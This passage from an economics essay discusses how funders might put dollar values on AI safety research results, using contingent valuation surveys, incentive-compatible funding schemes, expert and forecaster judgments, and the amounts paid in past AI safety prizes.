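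Where two designs seemed equally good, Carson and colleagues chose the one likely to produce the lower figure. Interviewers showed no pictures of oiled birds and explained that the spill threatened no bird species with extinction. Just before the vote, they read out reasons other people had given for voting against, such as having more important things to spend the money on, and the researchers counted "not sure" as a vote against.

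| One-time tax per household | Share voting for the plan |
|---|---|
| $10 | 67% |
| $30 | 52% |
| $60 | 51% |
| $120 | 34% |

Interviewers then asked those who had voted for the plan about a higher price and everyone else about a lower one. Carson and colleagues used both answers to estimate that the median household would pay about $30. They multiplied this by roughly 91 million English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion, which they presented as a lower bound.

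The same answers also support much higher totals. If each household would pay only the lowest amount consistent with its answers, the mean is $53.60 and the total is $4.87 billion. Fitting a smooth curve to the answers raises the total to $7.19 billion. The median is the highest tax that would win a majority, but a funder who wants the social value needs the mean, because the total is the mean times the number of households. The mean depends heavily on the 9% who would pay more than $250. They account for $22 of the $53.60, and nobody asked them how much more they would pay.

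Some people voted against the plan for reasons unrelated to its value. About 18% objected, unprompted, that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for all of it. Removing the effect of that objection raises the median from $30 to $37. A survey about AI safety would probably draw more objections of this kind, since many people would say that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars should pay for its own safeguards.

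Exxon settled for $1 billion in damages and restitution, on top of more than $2 billion it spent on the response and restoration. The settlement also reflects what each side expected to happen in court, so it doesn't confirm the survey's figure.

### The NOAA panel's conditions

Both sides of the argument that followed had money at stake. Alaska had paid for the survey. After the settlement, Exxon and the oil industry's trade association hired a consulting firm to study contingent valuation, according to the economics magazine Choices (1993). The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for oil-spill claims, asked a panel of social scientists whether the method could be trusted. Robert Solow chaired the panel with Kenneth Arrow, whose work on why firms underinvest in research came up earlier.

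*Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) sets demanding conditions for surveys that ask people what they would pay. Researchers should draw a random sample, keep refusals low and preferably interview people in person. They should carefully test the questionnaire, including any photographs. The main question should be a vote on a stated tax, with the option of not answering. Before the vote, interviewers should remind people of similar places that remain unharmed and of other things they could buy with the money. Afterwards, they should ask why each person voted as they did, and check that people understood and believed in the plan. When unsure about a design choice, researchers should pick the option that tends to lower the estimate.

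The panel preferred a vote because it removes a reason to lie. People asked for the most they would pay can name a huge sum to show support, without having to pay it. In a single yes-or-no vote on a compulsory tax, people do best by voting according to whether they think the plan is worth the price. This argument doesn't apply to a second question at a new price, because someone who has just accepted $30 may suspect that a government asking for $60 would waste the difference.

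Arrow and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever runs the survey. They would call a result unreliable if, among other things, many people refused to take part or the answers didn't respond enough to the size of the harm. They also expected even good surveys to overstate what people would really pay, and knew of no mechanical way to correct for it. But if a survey met their conditions, they thought its answers were reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point in assessing damages. The Exxon Valdez survey had met most of the conditions, but Arrow and colleagues thought it hadn't adequately checked whether people believed what they were told about how fully and quickly Prince William Sound would recover.

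### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The strongest evidence against the method comes from William Desvousges and colleagues, who asked three separate groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds dying in oil-filled ponds. One group heard that the measure would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. The average answer was around $80 in every group. It may be reasonable to pay less per bird as the number rises, but these answers imply that the 198,000 birds after the first 2,000 are worth almost nothing.

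The questionnaire's wording may explain part of this. Arrow and colleagues point out that it also described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so people may have seen both as tiny. But other studies found the same pattern. In one, people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than those in one region.

This failure would be very serious for AI safety, where the small probabilities involved are harder to picture than numbers of birds. Suppose a survey finds that American households would pay an average of $30 to cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe by one in a million. With about 130 million households, that comes to $3.9 billion, close to the $3.4 billion we get by valuing each American life at $10 million. But if another group would also pay about $30 for a cut of 100 in a million, the survey total stays at $3.9 billion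 while the value based on lives rises to $340 billion. The first match was a coincidence, and the funder has learned only that people would give about $30 to a cause like this.

People also have trouble with very small probabilities when their own lives are at stake. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses a 1998 experiment that asked subjects to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and say whether they would swallow one for $220,000. About half refused. At a $10 million value of a statistical life, a one-in-a-billion risk is worth one cent. Taken literally, a refusal implies that the person values their life at more than $220 trillion. People are probably responding to the thought of the deadly pill rather than to the probability of swallowing it.

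### Saying and paying

People also say they would pay more than they actually do. The NOAA panel reviewed some early comparisons of survey answers with real behaviour. In Norway, people said they would pay significantly more for membership of an environmental organisation than they did when given a real chance to contribute. In Montana, researchers asked one group whether it would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers and asked a similar group for actual cash. More people agreed when the gift was hypothetical, but those who agreed offered similar amounts in both groups. Even for strawberries, a reanalysis found that survey answers overstated how much people would buy at a given price, sometimes by 50%.

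Overstatement of this size matters fairly little to a funder, because the award depends only weakly on the value. Insensitivity to scale can do far more harm, because a hundredfold error could make a $1 billion result appear to be worth $10 million, well below the $60 million needed to attract even one team in the livestock example.

### Hausman's objection and the reply

The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman offered an explanation for the seabird result. Many people in these surveys would pay nothing and others name a substantial sum, which is also how people give to charity. They concluded that the answers express approval of a good cause and the "warm glow" of supporting it, so they don't measure what the particular benefit is worth. In 2012 Hausman argued that the main problems with contingent valuation had persisted through two decades of research. People still overstated what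 they would pay, demanded far more to give something up than they would pay to keep it, and gave answers that barely depended on scale. He thought having no number was better than having one from this method.

Carson and colleagues reply that answers to good surveys do depend on what is on offer. In their own survey, people would pay more if they expected the next spill to be much worse than the Exxon Valdez, and less if they doubted that the escort ships would work. Only three of the 1,043 respondents agreed to pay more than 2% of their income. When another organisation repeated the survey two years later, the estimates were almost identical.

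The repeat shows the answers were stable, but a warm glow could be stable too. The link between beliefs and payments is also weaker evidence than it looks, since someone who already likes a plan may be more willing to believe it will work. A better test is to describe different amounts of the benefit to randomly chosen groups and compare what they would pay, as the seabird study did. Carson and colleagues cite well-designed surveys whose answers depend on what is being valued, so we can't assume every survey will fail. But a funder should give little weight to a survey that hasn't passed this test.

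Their other reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that a court that refuses to use any figure for people who never visit Prince William Sound in effect sets their loss at zero. A safety funder has more options than a court. It can value lives or ask experts, so it doesn't have to choose between a poor survey and no figure at all.

More recent guidance covers choice experiments as well as contingent valuation, and health as well as the environment. It puts more emphasis than the NOAA panel did on whether respondents believe their answers could affect what the government does and what they will pay. It would be hard to give respondents that belief in a survey about a prize that a private foundation might not offer.

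### What people have said about AI

No published survey appears to have asked the public what they would pay for a specific AI safety result. The sums described as willingness to pay in Jones and in Growiec and Prettner come from economic models, not surveys.

Pollsters have mostly asked about attitudes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and the institute campaigns for AI regulation, so true support may be lower.

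*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research poll that asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter rules against America's lead over China. A majority still preferred the stricter rules. This is closer to a valuation, but nobody knows how much the lead is worth to a voter in dollars. The price can matter a lot, since support in the Exxon Valdez votes fell from two-thirds at $10 to one-third at $120.

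Economists have put a money value on research by using surveys that ask people what they would pay for it (contingent valuation). *Willingness to pay for basic research* (2016) applies this method to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, to estimate what the collider is worth to people who will never use it. People can value the search for new particles without knowing what physicists will find. But a safety measure is valuable because of the harm it prevents, so researchers have to tell survey respondents how much harm that is.

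For the weight-security measure, interviewers would have to explain what model weights are, what a thief could do with them, and how much the measure lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The public can't supply that last number, $\Delta p$. A survey can help the funder estimate $H$, the size of the harm, but $\Delta p$ has to come from another source. If the funder tells people that the measure lowers the chance by 20 in a million when it really lowers it by 2 in a million, even honest answers will give the wrong value.

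Surveys are probably more useful for comparing harms than for pricing them. Arrow and colleagues note that market researchers predict relative demand better than absolute demand. They suggest valuing a few standard oil spills thoroughly, then asking people whether preventing a new spill is worth more or less than preventing one of those. A safety funder could similarly ask people whether they would pay more to prevent a month-long power grid failure caused by a stolen AI model or a familiar harm, such as a pandemic as bad as Covid-19. People would not have to name dollar amounts, but the funder would need a reliable value for preventing that familiar harm.

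A survey of Americans also leaves out what the measure is worth to people in other countries. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, makes a similar point about later generations in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). People who don't yet exist can't reveal what survival is worth to them, so their interests count only as far as living people care about them.

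### Making honesty pay

Economists have also designed schemes in which people pay real money and still have a reason to tell the truth. In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out how to do this for a public good, by charging people for the effect that their answer has on everyone else.

Suppose three donors, Ana, Ben and Carla, are deciding whether to buy a $90,000 test for deceptive behaviour in AI models. If they go ahead, each pays $30,000. The test is worth $70,000 to Ana, $40,000 to Ben and $10,000 to Carla. After paying, Ana gains $40,000, Ben gains $10,000 and Carla loses $20,000. Together they gain $30,000, so they should buy it.

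Ben and Carla together would lose $10,000 if the test were bought, so without Ana they would turn it down. Ana's answer changes the decision, so she pays an extra $10,000, the amount the others lose. Ben and Carla pay nothing extra, because the decision would be the same if either were left out. Ana can't gain by exaggerating, since the test goes ahead anyway. If she understates its value enough to stop the purchase, she gives up a net gain of $30,000. Carla could block the purchase by claiming a loss of more than $50,000, but she would then owe the $50,000 that Ana and Ben would have gained, which is more than the $20,000 loss she would avoid.

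However, the payments don't match the cost. Ana's extra $10,000 has to leave the group, because Ben and Carla would have a reason to change their answers if they expected to share it. Carla also ends up $20,000 worse off, so the scheme works only if she can't opt out. If nobody can be forced to take a loss, each donor can pay only the part of the cost that the others' values don't cover, which is $40,000 for Ana, $10,000 for Ben and nothing for Carla. They are all better off and still have no reason to lie, but their payments raise only $50,000 of the test's $90,000 cost, and an outside funder has to provide the rest.

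Collusion is a worse problem. Suppose the test is worth $40,000 each to Ana and Ben and nothing to Carla. The total of $80,000 is less than the cost, so they shouldn't buy it. But if Ana and Ben both agree to claim it's worth $100,000 to them, the purchase goes ahead. Either claim alone would be enough for that, so neither pays anything extra. Each gains $10,000, and Carla loses $30,000. There are only a handful of AI developers and they already know each other, so an agreement like this would be easy to make.

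Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, works through voluntary gifts. If person $i$ gives $g_i$ to a project, the project receives

$$F = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{g_i}\right)^2$$

and a sponsor pays the difference between $F$ and the gifts. One person who gives $100 attracts no match, so the project gets $100. If 100 people give $1 each, it gets $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900.

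The formula is meant to correct for free-riding. Normally people stop giving when another dollar for the project is worth less than a dollar to them personally, even if it is worth far more to everyone together. With 100 people giving $1 each, an extra dollar from one of them brings the project about $100, so each keeps giving until another dollar for the project is worth only one cent to them. That last dollar is then worth exactly a dollar to the 100 people combined. This assumes they know what others are giving and ignore who pays for the match.

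The match can grow to more than any sponsor could pay. If a million people gave $1 each, the formula would award the project $1 trillion. Sponsors therefore set aside a fixed pool and scale every match down to fit, so people no longer have quite the right incentive to give. The scheme is also easy to cheat. A $100 gift from one person gets no match, but if that person splits it among 100 fake accounts, the formula awards the project $10,000. If they run the project, they can keep the money. Sponsors have to check that donors are real, and even real donors can agree to support one another's projects.

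Both schemes reward people for honestly reporting what they think a result is worth, but neither helps them work out its value. A developer deciding whether to help pay for a shared security tool probably has a fair idea of what a theft would cost the company. Its honest answer could help a funder decide how much of the award developers should pay, but like a bid in a patent auction, it would leave out harm to outsiders.

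## Asking experts and forecasters to value research

Members of the public can say what a safer world is worth to them, but they can't judge how much safer a piece of research makes it. Researchers, grantmakers and practised forecasters should be better at judging this. Several groups have asked them to value research, using methods that range from detailed models to ranked lists used to allocate real money.

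### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released cost-effectiveness models of programmes that try to draw people into AI safety research. The models count benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work (50 weeks of 40 hours) done today by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work has to be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI models resist inputs designed to fool them.

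Other work counts for more or less than this standard year. The modellers weight each year of a person's career by role, ability, topic and productivity, by the chance that the person is still in AI, and by how far in the future it is. A programme's benefit is the weighted total with the programme minus the total without it.

One of the programmes, the Trojan Detection Challenge, was a prize contest at a leading machine-learning conference. It offered about $50,000 for work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, and cost about $65,000 in total. The modellers estimated its benefit in four steps.

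| Step | QARYs so far |
|---|---|
| About 200 entrants each move 1% of a 60-year career into safety research | 120 |
| A professor counts as ten scientists, an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one | 45 |
| Trojans count as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and scientists, professors and PhD students (but not engineers) shift 2% of their later research towards them | 360 |
| Productivity changes with age, some people leave AI, and each year's delay makes research 20% less valuable | 26 |

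That comes to roughly 390 QARYs per million dollars. For comparison, $500,000 would pay a scientist of ten times average ability to study trojans for a year. In the models, that work is worth 84 QARYs, or about 170 per million dollars, so by these estimates the prize was more than twice as cost-effective.

The ranking depends heavily on the weight for topic. The models also score an imaginary prize for making AI systems less inclined to seek power, with $15,000 less in prize money. The Center considers that topic ten times as relevant as trojans, and the benefit rises to 490 QARYs, 19 times as many. The modellers acknowledge that two plausible views of relevance could lead to estimates of final impact that differ more than a thousandfold. They also discount later research, arguing that early work shapes a young field. Somebody who thinks the best safety research needs more advanced AI systems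 might instead treat research as 20% more valuable with each year of delay, and would then value work done eight years from now about 26 times as highly as the models do.

Readers raised more specific objections. One calculated that the models' estimate for a conference social came to about half a QARY per attendee, which they found surprisingly high. Another asked how the modellers knew how many people had changed topic. The modellers replied that they had asked people with direct experience of the programmes, and that surveying participants before and after would be better. A commenter on the companion post, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, couldn't find the tenfold weight for ability in the published code.

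A more basic problem for pull funding is that QARYs measure work, not results. The Trojan Detection Challenge would have scored the same 26 if nobody had found any trojans. So QARYs can't supply $V$ for an award that pays only on success. They could help value a side effect of the award, which is keeping some of the losing teams in the field.

### Comparing research works in pairs

A judge who can't say what a paper is worth may still be able to say that it is worth ten times as much as another. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Nuño Sempere, 2022) tested this with six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Each spent one to two hours comparing 15 works, which ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. They used an app that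 showed two works at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

Sempere gave one paper a value of 1 and used the comparisons to value every other work relative to it. If two chains of answers put a work at 60 and 20 times the value of the reference paper, and a direct comparison puts it at 25 times, the estimate is the geometric mean of the three, about 31.

The judges roughly agreed on the order of the works but not on how much more valuable one was than another. One judge rated the best work about 100,000 times as valuable as the worst (5.1 orders of magnitude), and another rated it about four trillion times as valuable (12.6 orders). A commenter defended ratios of this size by arguing that a stub of a wiki article might have 100,000 times fewer readers than an influential book, concern an issue a thousand times less important and contain a thousand times fewer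 new points, which multiplies to 100 billion. The argument is reasonable, but this enormous ratio comes from multiplying three loose guesses.

Judges also contradicted themselves. One judge's answers along a chain of works implied that the last was 400 times as valuable as the first, but he put the ratio at 33 when he compared the two directly. Another took particular care to be consistent, but his answers still implied ratios of both 10 and 50,000 for the same pair. Sempere had expected the combined answers to be a best guess at the truth, but he became more sceptical. He notes that the judges had little time and that some weren't sure what "value" meant.

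Statistics can reduce some of this noise. Jonas Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, discusses how to get from such comparisons to values. In a simple model, each work $i$ has a value $v_i$, and a judge who compares it with work $j$ reports a ratio $r_{ij}$ with some error:

$$\log r_{ij} = \log v_i - \log v_j + \text{error}$$

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the answers. But the fit stays the same if every value is multiplied by a thousand, so comparisons alone cannot show whether the works are worth thousands of dollars or millions.

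Later in 2022 Sempere tried again with nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had made in 2018. Six people compared the grants with the app. Five of them also built a tree of estimates, which compares grants within a category and then compares the categories. A person's two 90% ranges for the same grant often didn't overlap. The group then talked for an hour and estimated again, after which most of the ranges overlapped.

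That agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy. The participants may have learned from one another or deferred to whoever sounded most confident. Sempere had given them all the same briefing, which contained some of his own opinions. Wide ranges also overlap easily. For one grant, a participant's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 on a scale where all nine grants together were worth about 100.

For important decisions, Sempere now recommends spelling out how a project is supposed to reduce risk. He tried this on a grant for AI governance research at Oxford. He assumed a 12% chance that somebody builds AI with general human-level abilities before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, a 90% chance that Google DeepMind builds it in that case, and a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well. Multiplying these gives a risk reduction of 0.16 percentage points, but he reported 0.081,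 apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he reported 0.52 points, although multiplying his ranges gives an average of about 0.052.

These slips support his recommendation. Readers can redo the multiplication and find them, or object that 5 points is too optimistic, but they have no way to check whether one paper is 33 or 400 times as valuable as another.

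### Dividing play money

A 2026 entry in an essay contest on what the OpenAI Foundation should do with its money makes a proposal specifically for pull funding. The foundation would first pay for ideas and collect a long list of outcomes that current programmes aren't on track to achieve. AI safety researchers would then meet to value them, perhaps by dividing play money among the outcomes. Lawyers, economists and forecasters would work out which outcomes a contract could specify. The essay puts the total cost at a few million dollars.

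It suggests the researchers might value automated circuit tracing (software that finds which of a model's internal components work together to produce a particular output) at $1.2 billion, and an hour's meeting between an AI safety expert and the president at $80 million. Both figures are illustrations, and no panel has met to test them.

Asking experts to divide play money between research results would force them to make trade-offs, which rating each result out of ten doesn't. But the dollar values depend on how much play money the organisers hand out. An expert who gives 12% of the purse to circuit tracing values it at $1.2 billion if the purse is $10 billion, but at $120 million if the purse is $1 billion. Experts also have reason to misstate their views. An expert who considers circuit tracing and a test for deception equally valuable, but expects everyone else to support the test, does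 best by putting the whole purse on circuit tracing.

The organisers would also need to say whether they want the value of an outcome or the size of the award. Suppose attempts at circuit tracing cost as much and succeed as often as attempts at the livestock vaccine. If $1.2 billion is the value of the outcome, the right award is about $187 million. If $1.2 billion is the award, the outcome would have to be worth about $38 quadrillion to justify it, which is eleven times the combined value of all American lives at $10 million each. Experts should state the value and leave the funder to calculate the award.

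### Evaluators who direct real money

On Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, evaluators read applications for real grants and rank the projects, and donors decide whose rankings to follow. An evaluator earns 2% of the money that donors direct through them, and the platform takes another 3%. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with a new round every three months.

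The method developed from one that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) uses. Each of the fund's evaluators states how much good additional money would do at each project as the project's funding grows. An algorithm then takes the evaluators in turn and allocates money to the projects they rate highest. In 2025 the fund used twelve evaluators to recommend about $34 million in grants.

On Lightcone Commons, evaluators and donors write down an order of spending, such as project Alpha up to $100,000, then Beta. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a donor with $2 million wants to fund Alpha up to $100,000, and a donor with $1 million wants to fund it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the smaller donor pays the last $50,000 alone, bringing that donor's total to about $83,000.

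*Lightcone Commons: what I funded and why* (2026) is one evaluator's unusually detailed account of the first round. The evaluator reports that about $5 million moved on their recommendations, for a fee of $100,000. Policy work received 53% of the money and AI safety research only 4%, partly because the evaluator didn't feel able to recognise good safety research. Between 30% and 40% went to people the evaluator was close to or had another conflict of interest with, and the evaluator disclosed all of these conflicts to donors. The evaluator's stated reason for one $100,000 grant is that it seemed sensible and that they couldn't remember the details.

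The evaluator hadn't expected to direct so much money, and would have spent more time on the work if they had. Other people suggested that the amount was large because the evaluator's list was so different from everyone else's. Evaluators who back the same projects split the cost of funding them, and therefore the fee. This rewards evaluators for finding projects that others have missed, but it rewards merely eccentric taste just as much. Donors can stop following an evaluator whose picks turn out badly, though with research it may take years to find out.

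These rankings show where the next dollar would do the most good, not what a finished result is worth. A funder could still use the system to help set an award by listing "add to the award for protecting model weights" as a project and seeing how much evaluators would allocate to it before they preferred an ordinary grant. Unlike play money, those dollars have other uses, so the evaluators' answer accounts for what the funder would give up. The method can't reveal very large values, though, because evaluators allocating $20 million can't show that a result is worth $1 billion.

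### Forecasts that depend on a result

Forecasters could in principle estimate $\Delta p$, the fall in risk, which surveys can't supply. They would estimate the chance of a catastrophe if developers install a security measure and if they don't, and $\Delta p$ would be the difference. The essay that proposes play money suggests a prize for a cheap measure that lowers the risk of weight theft by some percentage "according to independent superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Their forecasts would decide whether the funder pays.

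However, the difference between two honest forecasts may not be the measure's effect. Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out careful or careless about AI, and catastrophe has a 1% chance in a careful world and a 3% chance in a careless one. The measure does nothing, but developers install it in 60% of careful worlds and 20% of careless ones. A good forecaster will put the risk at 1.5% if developers install it and 2.3% if they don't, because installation is a sign of a careful world. At $3.4 billion for each one-in-a-million cut in risk to Americans, a funder who mistook that gap for the measure's effect would value a useless measure at about $28 trillion.

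Asking forecasters to imagine two worlds that differ only in whether they have the measure avoids this mistake, but nobody can observe both. A funder could make the question testable by choosing at random which of several equally promising measures to support, so that the choice gives no information about how careful the world is. This works only if people can observe the outcome within a few years.

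It is hard to reward accurate forecasts of catastrophe. Forecasters usually earn a score based on how close their probability was to what happened. The common Brier score squares the gap, so if there is no catastrophe, a forecast of 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% gets a penalty of 0.000001. That difference is far too small to reward careful work. If the catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to pay or collect. It is also practically impossible to tell a yearly risk of 40 in a million from one of 20 in a million by waiting to see what happens. It would take about 115,000 years without a catastrophe to raise the odds of the lower figure relative to the higher one tenfold.

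Only one of the two conditions comes true, so the forecast for the other can't be scored. Conditional prediction markets deal with this by refunding bets whose condition fails. This is fair to the traders, but the funder learns nothing about what would have happened under the other condition.

Another approach, reciprocal scoring, pays forecasters for predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say. If everybody expects the other group to reason well, the best strategy is to reason well too. But the payment rewards agreement, so it doesn't penalize mistakes that both groups share.

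Forecasters are more useful for the near-term steps that lead to a social value. Within five years it will be clear whether half of the leading developers have installed a measure, whether attackers have beaten it, and whether anybody has reported a theft of weights. A funder can also ask forecasters how likely a comparable measure is to appear by 2029 without an award, which helps to estimate the counterfactual share, $c$. If the funder decides against the award, that forecast can be checked against what happens.

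### Where forecasters and AI experts disagree

Forecasters and specialists give very different estimates of the risk itself. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, the figure that Growiec and Prettner use, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The institute later brought together 22 people for another project. The worried side, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute chose these participants because they disagreed, so their estimates don't represent either profession.

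The tournament's shorter-range questions offer some test of the two groups. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025, so both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But forecasting AI progress is different from forecasting extinction, and the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on extinction. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, so a funder should commission new ones before relying on either group's median.

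The award rises so slowly with the value that the eightfold gap between the medians changes it by less than 40%. With the livestock vaccine's costs and odds, the award for a result that removes a thousandth of the risk would be roughly $321 million using the superforecasters' median and $442 million using the experts'. A funder could reasonably pick a sum between them and put its remaining effort into checking whether the result removes a thousandth of the risk, which neither median helps to determine.

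### Judges who value their own field

The people best placed to value research usually work in the same field and often know the people they are judging. In Sempere's first experiment, Linch Zhang rated one of his own posts much higher than the other judges did, though he rated another on the low side. The Center for AI Safety chose the relevance weights in models of its own programmes. Judges can be biased without being dishonest, because people tend to choose topics they already think are important.

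In many fields, results eventually correct such opinions. *How do we know that "good research" is good?* (Ruby, 2024) argues that research on aligning superintelligent AI lacks this check, because nobody can yet try it on the systems it is meant for. Researchers have to rely on the opinions of other respected researchers, who earned respect in the same way. A whole field can then agree that an approach is promising when it doesn't work.

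Adding more judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.6, six judges are worth 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are worth less than 1.7. The actual correlation in AI safety is unknown, but the pool is small. Four of the six judges in Sempere's first experiment also took part in the second. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, mentions that he had already worked on four rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund when he became a Lightcone evaluator.

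A funder would gain more from adding a few judges from computer security, insurance or pandemic planning than from adding another dozen alignment researchers. It can also exclude each judge's score for their own speciality and collect written estimates before the judges talk to each other. Repeating a few comparisons in different words would show how far to trust each judge's answers.

The funder then has to combine the estimates that still differ. Suppose one judge values a result at $10 million and another at $10 billion. The geometric mean, which Sempere used, is $316 million, while the ordinary average is about $5 billion. The geometric mean is sensible if the judges are making noisy guesses at the same quantity. But if they hold rival theories and either could be right, the ordinary average is the expected value, which the geometric mean greatly understates. At the vaccine's costs, the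 award would be about $122 million using the geometric mean and $266 million using the ordinary average.

### Fixing the scale in money

Pairwise comparisons, play money and QARYs all need at least one item with a known dollar value. In *Austin's Scores*, Austin instead put dollar values directly on finished forecasting projects. He trusted his ranking more than the dollar values, which he could imagine changing by a factor of two. He also felt that the money a project had raised was influencing him.

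A funder could base its valuation on what it normally pays for research, but this gives inconsistent prices. Under the Center for AI Safety's models, funding the talented scientist costs about $6,000 per QARY, while funding a PhD student costs about $29,000. The Trojan Detection Challenge's 26 QARYs would be worth $155,000 at the scientist's price and $750,000 at the student's.

A price for risk reduction is closer to what the funder wants, but estimates of it differ even more. Linch Zhang has suggested that funders should be prepared to pay $100 million to $1 billion to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. That is $1 million to $10 million for each one-in-a-million reduction, compared with $3.4 billion if each American life is valued at $10 million. A security measure that lowers the risk by 20 in a million would be worth $20 million to $200 million using Zhang's range, and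 $68 billion using the value of American lives. If the measure had the same costs as the livestock vaccine, a value of $20 million would be too low to justify any award, $200 million would justify about $102 million, and $68 billion would justify about $418 million. The choice between these prices depends on whose money it is and what else it could buy, which expertise in AI can't settle.

The funder's anchor should be close in value to the result in question, because judges who were off by a factor of twelve across a chain of three comparisons will do worse across a longer one. For the weight-security measure, a good anchor would be another security improvement that a developer or government recently paid for, with a separate allowance for the harm to outsiders that the buyer ignored.

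## What has been paid so far for AI safety results

Funders and AI companies have already bought some safety work, and the prices they paid could provide the dollar figures that expert comparisons lack. A payment is better evidence of value than an opinion, because the buyer gave up other uses of the money. But it usually sets only a lower limit on the value. A foundation that gives $1 million to a project presumably thinks the expected benefit is worth at least that much, and may think it is worth fifty times more. The amount paid also depends on how much money the foundation had and how little the researchers would accept.

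### Eight prizes compared

The table compares eight prizes for safety research or arguments about AI risk. A dash means no payment or reason is on record.

| Year | Prize and target | Offered | Paid | Judging | Reason given for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AI Alignment Prize, first round: any public work on alignment | $5,000 | $15,000 | Three organisers | Raised because of the number and quality of entries |
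| 2022 | Eliciting Latent Knowledge: ways to get a model to report what it knows | $5,000–$50,000 per proposal | $274,000 | The Alignment Research Center | – |
| 2022 | Inverse Scaling Prize: tasks that larger models do worse | $250,000 | $55,000 | A panel with outside reviewers | – |
| 2022 | Future Fund: arguments that change its forecasts about AI | $15,000–$1.5 million per entry | None expected since the funder's collapse | The fund, with superforecasters as a check | Errors could waste hundreds of millions; a bold test of prizes |
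| 2023 | AI Alignment Awards: two problems in alignment | Up to $100,000 | $57,000–$101,000 | Expert judges | – |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy: arguments about AI timelines and risk | $225,000 | $225,000, plus a separate $75,000 | A panel | – |
| 2026 | Jane Street: find the hidden trigger in a model | $50,000 | – | Checking the trigger | – |
| 2026 | Corrigibility Research Fund: finished research | $40,000 for September, at least $60,000 for December | $27,000, then $48,000 | One manager | Ad hoc |

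These payments total less than $900,000 and are a poor guide to what the work cost. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, received 197 proposals for eliciting latent knowledge and paid an average of about $1,400 per proposal. That covers nine hours of work at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers. AI Alignment Awards received 118 entries and gave $1,000 each to five of them and between $5,000 and $16,000 each to seven. That is at most about $860 per entry, or less than six hours of work at the same rate. Many entrants probably worked for longer than that, just as teams in the driverless-car and spaceflight contests spent more than the prize money.

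Funders can also pay out much less than they were prepared to. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered $100,000 for the best entry, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. The organisers wanted examples of tasks on which language models do worse as they get bigger, since such tasks might reveal dangers that grow with scale. No entry met the standard for a first or second prize, so they gave out eleven third prizes, a total of $55,000 out of a possible $250,000. The payout reflects what entrants found, so the amount offered is better evidence of what the organisers hoped for. Within months, researchers at Google reported that the trend reversed on six of the eleven winning tasks when they tested a still larger model.

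A sponsor may be paying for something other than the result. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, offered $20,000 in 2026 for three short essays and said he wanted to find a research collaborator to hire. If a recruiter would have charged him $20,000 to find the same person, the essays cost him nothing. Jane Street, a trading firm, may have had a similar motive for its $50,000 backdoor puzzle, since it recruits people who are good at puzzles. It trained a model to behave differently when given a secret trigger, then invited the public to find the trigger. OscarD cites the puzzle as evidence that some interpretability problems suit prizes because the answers are easy to check, but the prize amount isn't a measure of what a general method for finding backdoors would be worth.

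### $1.5 million for changing a funder's mind

The largest offer in the table came from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) gave the fund's probabilities for three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human labour across the economy. Two of these were a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe.

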